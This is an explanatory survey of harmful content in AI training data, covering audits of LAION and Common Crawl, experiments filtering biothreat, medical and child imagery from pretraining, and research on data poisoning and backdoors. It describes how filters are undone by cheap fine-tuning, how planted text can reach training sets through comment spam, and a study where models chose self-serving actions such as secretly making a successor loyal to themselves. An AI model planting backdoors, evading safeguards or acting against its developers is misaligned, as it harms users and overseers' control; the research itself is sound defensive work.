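Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés in the whole dataset from a small sample. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully. They discarded everything that was illegible, fake or not a résumé, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that agreed with a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year.

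The sample was one thousandth of the dataset and contained 168 résumés, so the simplest estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000. A count of 168 in a random sample has a typical error of about $\sqrt{168}\approx 13$, or 13,000 after scaling up. With a correction for making several estimates at once, the 95% range runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and Hong and colleagues report the lower end, "at least 136,000". Even the upper end leaves out résumés that the English keywords missed and those of people with no public profile. Some of the 168 résumés listed a home address, disability or criminal record, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

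The blurring tool also missed many faces. It detected about 91% of faces in its makers' test, but the dataset has billions of pictures, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool left at least 100 million images of real faces unblurred. Users can also switch it off.

Some of the information in these counts was not secret. Many people post a résumé because they want strangers to read it, and a news site may have had a parent's permission to name a sick child. Hong and colleagues argue that agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to every later use. Laws on this point differ by country, and American state laws often exempt information that a person has made public.

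### Hateful captions as LAION grew

Dataset builders sometimes hope that bad examples will matter less as a dataset grows. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such examples become rarer. They compared captions in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, with captions in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, or 16 million captions in total.

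The classifier estimated separate probabilities that each caption was hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive, and a caption counted if any of the three exceeded 0.5. The share of captions that counted was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a relative rise of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious figure of 12%, which they get by comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger.

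The rate rose, but it was about three captions in a thousand in both datasets. The rise may have little to do with the dataset's size. LAION had lowered the minimum score for how well a caption fits its picture from 0.3 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that it also drew on poorer parts of Common Crawl. Doubling a dataset without lowering the standard might not raise the rate.

The measurement is imperfect. One caption that the classifier scored as 90% likely to be hateful was a political headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or ordinary campaigning. A different classifier might give quite different percentages, though it would have to err differently on the two datasets to reverse the comparison.

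Filtering a dataset by image alone can leave hateful captions in it. LAION's score for explicit content is based only on the image, and 0.24% of the entries it marked as safe had captions that the classifier flagged as likely to be hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures beside them were inoffensive.

### Harmful text in Common Crawl

Text audits find higher rates, partly because a web page is much longer than a caption and auditors use broader definitions. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examined a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered datasets made from it, C4 and FineWeb. The paper separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it. A guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, and a clinic's page about addiction is topical.

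One audit used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort pages from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4 according to written guidelines. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 3.9% of FineWeb and 2.1% of C4. Topical pages, which discuss harmful subjects without being toxic, made up 3.4% to 10.6%, depending on the source. Filters that can't distinguish these from toxic pages would therefore remove a lot of journalism, medicine and history.

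To check the sorting, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of the model's toxic flags, and the model caught 79% of the pages they labelled toxic. It did worst on hate and violence, where it mistook news reports of attacks for approval of them. The experts' set contained a far higher share of harmful pages than the web does, so the share of correct flags could be lower on ordinary pages, for the same reason that nearly all of Amazon's flags were wrong. The reported percentages of harmful pages are best read as "a few in a hundred".

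C4 looks the cleanest of the three, but its filter also removed harmless text. Its makers discarded every page that contained even one word from a blocklist. The list, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, includes "sex" as well as various slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the filter had removed harmless text about minorities. For example, the filter would discard a page on same-sex marriage, or an essay by someone describing the slurs they grew up with. A model trained on the filtered version therefore learns from less text that these groups wrote about themselves.

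All these text audits used samples, which can easily miss rare material. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, instead built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of text, covering the French, German, Italian and Swiss German parts of a dataset prepared for a Swiss language model. The index answers most searches in milliseconds and can match misspelled words as well as exact phrases. However, the auditor has to know what to search for, which random sampling doesn't require.

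### Copies and models that outlast a dataset

Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads from the official source but doesn't remove the copies people already have. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times by the time of Hong and colleagues' audit, and nobody has a list of those users. LAION urged everyone with the old LAION-5B to switch to the new version, or to compare the two and delete what LAION had deleted, but it can't make anyone do this.

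Old copies may also contain more harmful material than the audits suggest. A team that downloaded the pictures in 2022 would have received many that were gone by the time Stanford checked. In CommonPool, 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried in 2025 failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. Deleting a photograph from a website therefore doesn't remove it from copies already downloaded, and it may not prevent future downloads if another site also hosts the photograph. Hong and colleagues traced one military document showing a person's social security number to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool's link pointed to a copy on another site.

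When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, a member of LAION replied that the site hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION only linked to them.

Thiel considers the trained models a bigger problem than the datasets. Deleting a file from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model's weights. Stanford recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards, and Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of these. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, pointed out that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and said that Stability AI's own models were trained on a filtered part of the data. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after Stanford's report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator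 training source, researchers say*. By then many people had copied the model and built on it.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission had done so in five cases by the end of 2023, according to 404 Media, all involving improperly obtained data. Such an order works when one company holds the model, but it would achieve little against an open-weight model on thousands of home computers.

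### Effects on models, and datasets nobody can inspect

A careful audit can establish the minimum number of illegal images in a dataset, but not how much they changed a model. Thiel's report says that abuse images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on the models, especially where the same picture appeared repeatedly, but that a model could also produce such images by combining lawful pictures of children and of adult sex. The early Stable Diffusion models were trained on plenty of both, so counting links cannot separate the two explanations.

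Even a well-measured change in a dataset can affect models in opposite ways. Researchers compared how 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B labeled photographs of faces. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), moving to the larger dataset made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men as "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to use the label. The rise in hateful captions was the same for all the models, so it alone can't explain the difference.

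Audits also cover only published datasets. Thiel suspects that closed datasets have similar problems to varying degrees, and Google's experience supports this a little. Its developers examined LAION-400M, which they had used together with internal data for the first version of the image generator Imagen, and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google never released that model and says that later versions do not use LAION's data, but outsiders can't check what replaced it.

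Open projects are at a disadvantage because outsiders can audit their data. After LAION published its data, it faced a damaging report, took the dataset down and spent months repairing it, while companies that published nothing faced no comparable audit. Hong and colleagues worry that work like theirs could encourage developers to disclose even less. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some ways, but that their makers had become less open about the training data.

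## Experiments that remove harmful material from training data

Researchers measure the effect of harmful material on a model by training two models in the same way, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered copy, and giving both the same tests. Any clear difference between their scores probably comes from the removed material.

Such experiments are rare because each comparison requires pretraining at least two models from scratch. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, told Fortune (2025) that they are too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that the large AI companies could run them but reveal very little about their pretraining. OpenAI, for example, says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model. In *Deep Ignorance*, which Biderman helped to run, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out that none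 of the developers who mention such filtering give precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

### Removing knowledge about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues released the first version of their experiment in August 2025 and revised it for a conference in 2026. They wanted a language model that knew as little as possible about biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

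The filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset, and more than nine in ten pass this step. A classifier then estimates how likely each of the other documents is to concern the unwanted subject, so the filter can keep harmless pages that use the listed words, such as public health advice about pathogens. Looking up words takes little computing and the classifier sees less than a tenth of the documents, so even the most thorough version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

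The team then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it removed a flagged document only if the classifier flagged it too. The team replaced removed documents with others so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

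O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, which presents each answer to the model separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

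| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main phase | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Threat questions, multiple choice (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat questions, completion (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models still beat chance by about ten points, either because they had kept some knowledge or were good at ruling out wrong answers. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test. Each filter was used in only one training run, so differences of a point or two may be luck.

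The test favored the filter because the same collection of papers supplied both the blocklist's terms and the test questions, so the filter targeted exactly the subjects tested. It might do worse with a danger that nobody had catalogued. The team also did not train its models to match the best ones of their size, and even the unfiltered model got most of the threat questions wrong, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a model that knows far more.

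### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the subject its developer removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on the papers about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of text.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. Attackers can usually undo defences added after pretraining within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. Circuit breaking failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' threat scores. This suggests that circuit breaking only suppresses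 knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

Ten thousand steps is still not much work for an attacker, at one token of fine-tuning for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the whole attack would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and expect finding the right texts to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model with documents that their own filter had flagged, instead of the specialist papers, it regained less of its score. An attacker without the expertise to choose good papers would therefore be at a disadvantage, at least until somebody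 else compiled and shared a collection.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the improvement that unfiltered ones made in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of the improvement on other proteins. The filter was quite selective, although one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss and some others showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even in the largest model. Protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would need no special expertise to collect them.

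It may be possible to make filtering more expensive to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and interrupted training with steps that pushed the model to predict such text badly. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's performance as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the cost of a $100 attack, the attack would cost $2,000, which would deter a casual attacker but probably not an organised group.

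### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, because it calculates each new token from both its weights and the prompt. Filtering changes the weights, but it is meant to preserve the model's general ability to read, summarise and reason. The model can therefore answer questions about a chemistry article in its prompt, much as a person who knows no chemistry can answer questions about an article in front of them.

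O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

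This weakness matters more now that many AI systems can search the web. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly for this reason. However, a model needs little knowledge of a subject to answer a multiple-choice question when it is given an abstract that contains the answer. An attacker planning a long laboratory project would have to find many documents and recognise which ones mattered, and a model that had never learned the subject could give less help with that.

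### Filtering documents or single tokens

Anthropic ran a similar comparison in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested the resulting models on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That sounds like very little, but guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model could do beyond guessing:

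$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the model's margin over chance on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the completion test. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Anthropic's filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, but its maths results were too noisy to conclude much from.

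Chen and colleagues also tested several classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model. The best was a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they combined it with a smaller classifier that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. The combined filter failed, because models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked well by itself. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real web pages to predict these results. A developer who compares filters only on a convenient test set could easily pick the wrong one.

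Both teams deleted whole documents, which wastes useful text when only a small part is a problem, such as one sentence about food poisoning in an article about growing lettuce indoors. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but receives no penalty for predicting them badly, so training doesn't directly teach it to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also hides the tokens from the model.

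Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while leaving neighbouring subjects such as biology intact. They measured the effect by how much less computing an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. This was about 7,000 times less for the largest model trained with hidden tokens, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

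The difference was much smaller on exam questions, where both kinds of filtering brought the model close to chance on two medical tests. The factor of 7,000 is therefore a poor guide to practical ability. It is based on how well a model predicts text, and token filtering interferes directly with that. Still, filtering did harm free answers to common health questions, and one filtered model explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The token-filtered models were 10 to 20 times less correct on these questions than the unfiltered one, and document filtering did less damage.

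Token filtering was also more resistant to fine-tuning. Restoring the largest model's medical performance took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, a well-known unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The document filtering result is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where document filtering beat post-training defences by more than a factor of ten. The results possibly differ because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed material against false positives. The two teams also filtered different subjects and compared filtering with different defences, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

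Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, even small increases made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model on what remains, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in both studies that varied model size, and also in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. As model size increases, ability in the unwanted subject improves much more slowly with filtered training data than with unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

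### Removing children from an image generator's data

Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children away from adult sexual content assumes that an image generator will struggle to produce what was not in its training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, an extended version of a paper for a 2026 IEEE security conference. They could not lawfully or ethically experiment with abuse imagery, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from the training data, kept images of adults with glasses, and checked whether the trained model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

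Removing pictures of children was difficult. The team compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from pictures, captions or both. The best method found 94% of the children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. The filter left roughly 10,000 pictures of children in a dataset of 2.3 million images and about 519,000 in a dataset of 34 million.

The researchers then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

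$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With the filtered models, 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger one. Needing 12 attempts implies that between a fifth and a quarter of the pictures showed what the user wanted, and each picture takes only seconds to make. The unfiltered models needed fewer attempts, and the children in their pictures looked about seven on average, compared with about fifteen after filtering. But fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children removed nearly all the extra difficulty.

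Image generators can combine concepts, such as a giraffe and a raincoat, because they learn pictures in reusable parts. Captions mention far more combinations than any dataset illustrates, so a generator does best if it learns what glasses look like on a face and applies that to any face. The same ability makes the illegal combinations possible, and a developer can't remove it without ruining the generator.

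A perfect filter would not solve this for open-weight models. Creţu and colleagues showed this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The training data contained no pictures of the character, and no prompt the team tried could produce one. After they fine-tuned the model on a small set of pictures, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. A visual concept like this is much easier to restore than a body of scientific knowledge, because a few pictures can show nearly everything about how something looks.

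Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing images of children from training data offers limited protection for models behind a company's own website and none for open-weight models. Limited protection may still be useful when a company controls access, because each extra attempt a user makes gives the company's other safeguards another chance to detect them. Removing images of all people did stop an earlier generator from drawing people, but few customers would want a generator with that limitation.

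### The case for keeping some toxic text

People usually use models that developers have corrected after pretraining, so it makes sense to judge training data by how the corrected model behaves. A model trained on very little abusive content may be bad at recognising it, much as a new moderator who doesn't know a slur will leave it on the page. If so, filtering out all the abuse might make the model harder to correct.

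Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using language models with 1 billion parameters. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to C4, the heavily filtered web dataset described earlier. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% across the models, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that adding 4chan posts would not reduce the ordinary writing in any model's training data.

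The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The simplest was to add a polite instruction to the prompt. They also tried steering, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the model away from that pattern as it writes, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one standard test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

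| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic with every correction in the table. Under steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that, though the models trained on more 4chan text were still less toxic than the clean one.

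Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so rare ones share space with others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity more clearly and separately. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan data.

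The 4chan model's lower toxicity appears to be a real advantage, even though steering makes a model somewhat worse at ordinary language, and strong steering considerably worse. With weak steering, the 4chan model was both less toxic and better at predicting normal text than the clean model with medium steering.

The benefit of steering depends on who controls the model. Steering happens while the model runs, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. They would then have the model that scored 49.5 instead of the one that scored 41.4. The result also comes from one small model and one kind of unpleasant text, forum insults, which are mostly lawful to possess. The experiment doesn't support keeping illegal material or instructions for doing something dangerous in training data.

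Developers can also keep harmful subjects in the training data but change how the text treats them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, describes rewriting harmful web pages as educational material and turning the worst of them into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering alone gave mixed results in that work. After safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

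### Text about AI misbehaviour

Many stories on the internet depict AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model that learns to write as "an AI assistant" might base the assistant's behavior on these stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and used that study's unfiltered model as its baseline.

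Researchers gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one in line with its developers' wishes and one that served the AI's own interests. In one scenario, the AI has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The unfiltered base model chose the self-serving action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining documents, lowered this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%.

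The artificial documents covered the same kinds of situation as the scenarios, so the models had in a sense seen the answers. The team therefore wrote no documents for a second set of questions. On these, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and the bad examples made no difference. Each model was choosing between two written options, which is very different from an AI system acting over weeks in a real company. Still, adding good examples clearly worked better here than removing bad ones.

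Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which more bad examples make a behaviour easier to correct. But they also found that other ways of adding bad examples left a model worse after post-training, so the effect is not reliable.

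### Knowledge, tendency and the remaining conflicts

Most of the apparent disagreement between *Deep Ignorance* and the toxicity experiment comes from measuring different things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew certain facts, while Li and colleagues tested how a model tended to talk. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and appears in relatively few documents. A model can't guess the details of a laboratory method, but it needs no special information to be rude and can learn rudeness from many ordinary pages. Filtering also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

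Rathi and Radford also trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, which tests whether a model needs to understand a subject in order to refuse questions about it. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to notice that the subject was unfamiliar. Toxic language is different because it uses familiar words, and a model needs examples to tell an insult from a joke. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble applying different rules to different medical subjects.

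When Rathi and Radford trained a model on data without medical documents, it learned to refuse too broadly, turning down ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents avoided this problem in their experiment, but nobody has shown that it would do so for weapons research in a much larger model.

### What filtering costs in useful ability

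In these studies, filtering barely lowers average scores on general tests, but those averages can hide a serious loss in one field. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. With the classifier added at an ordinary threshold, it would have removed only 0.94%. Judging by the classifier's results, about nine in ten of the removed documents were probably harmless. A vaccine researcher using the model might quickly notice their loss.

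Filtering tends to reduce performance on subjects close to the removed material. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced performance in biology and had no effect on physics or the humanities. In the image experiment, one generator trained without images of children was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds include children. Both filtered generators were also worse at producing young women when prompted for a woman or a mother.

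Training a leading model twice, once on filtered data for the public and once on unfiltered data for vetted laboratories, would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. The method adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

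In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed about as much knowledge as filtering, and fine-tuning restored it about as slowly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Some skills may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. For instance, fixing a security hole in a program requires much the same understanding of the code as exploiting it.

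## Deliberate poisoning of training data

Subject-based filters look for documents about weapons, abuse or other known dangers. An attacker trying to corrupt a model can plant text that these filters would not flag, such as technical notes, product reviews or nonsense.

Planted text can shift a model's everyday answers. If enough pages claim that one make of car is more reliable than another, a model trained on them becomes a little more likely to repeat the claim. Planted text can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or subject, called the trigger. The made-up phrase in the earlier paint brand example would be a trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a phrase, so the rest of the training does little to correct the association between the phrase and the behaviour. The claim about cars is easier to correct because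 the dataset also contains honest reviews.

Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally on any test that leaves out the trigger.

### Early demonstrations

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could tamper with large datasets at a reasonable cost. Some datasets, like LAION-5B, are lists of links. If a linked site's domain expires, whoever buys it can change what later users of the dataset download. Developers also train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which can include a false edit even if a volunteer soon reverses it.

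That work showed how poison could get into a dataset. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would still affect a model after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data, and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Their four attacks aimed to make a model produce gibberish, hold false beliefs, comply with harmful requests or reveal its hidden instructions. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training, while the effect of the attack for harmful requests mostly disappeared. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

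### 250 documents at every model size

A tenth of a percent of a dataset of trillions of tokens is billions of tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

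The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gives to the $N$ tokens in a piece of text:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i}$$

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token loss, the same loss used in pretraining. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

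The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Larger models were no better protected. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the others. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data in the main runs and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

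The researchers also tested a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The same was true in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset:

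$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and dataset size has less and less effect. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

### Why the number matters

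Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, while one person could produce 250. If the number needed stays constant as datasets grow, attacks become easier, because larger datasets draw on more websites where someone could plant text. The poisoned documents also become harder for a developer, or a regulator making spot checks, to find by sampling.

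Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the pretraining result involved making models produce gibberish, and does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish.

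The percentage of poisoned data does matter for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, innocuous answers written by another model that had been told to love a subject such as Catholicism. The answers never mentioned the subject, but the fine-tuned models often came to favour it. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both of which are 40%. It usually had no trigger, so the clean examples may have diluted its effect, which they can't do to a backdoor.

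### Getting past the crawler and the filters

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get the documents collected by a crawler and past several filters. Anthropic argues that this is the main obstacle, and that knowing how many documents they need therefore gives attackers little help.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for quality and language. The overall chance is the product of the three:

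$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues allow for anywhere from 100,000 to a million. Doing this by hand would be a lot of work, but spammers already post automatically on this scale.

The estimate depends on the filters of one open dataset, Dolma 3, and large companies may use stricter ones. Some sites that display comments may also block automated posting. Planting text in online advertisements failed completely, because advertisements are usually missing from the text that crawlers save.

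Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Gibberish, the poison that Souly and colleagues tested most thoroughly, may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors, which had worked almost every time, weakened only slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. The clean training also stopped phrases that merely resembled the trigger from setting off that backdoor, which would make it harder to discover by accident.

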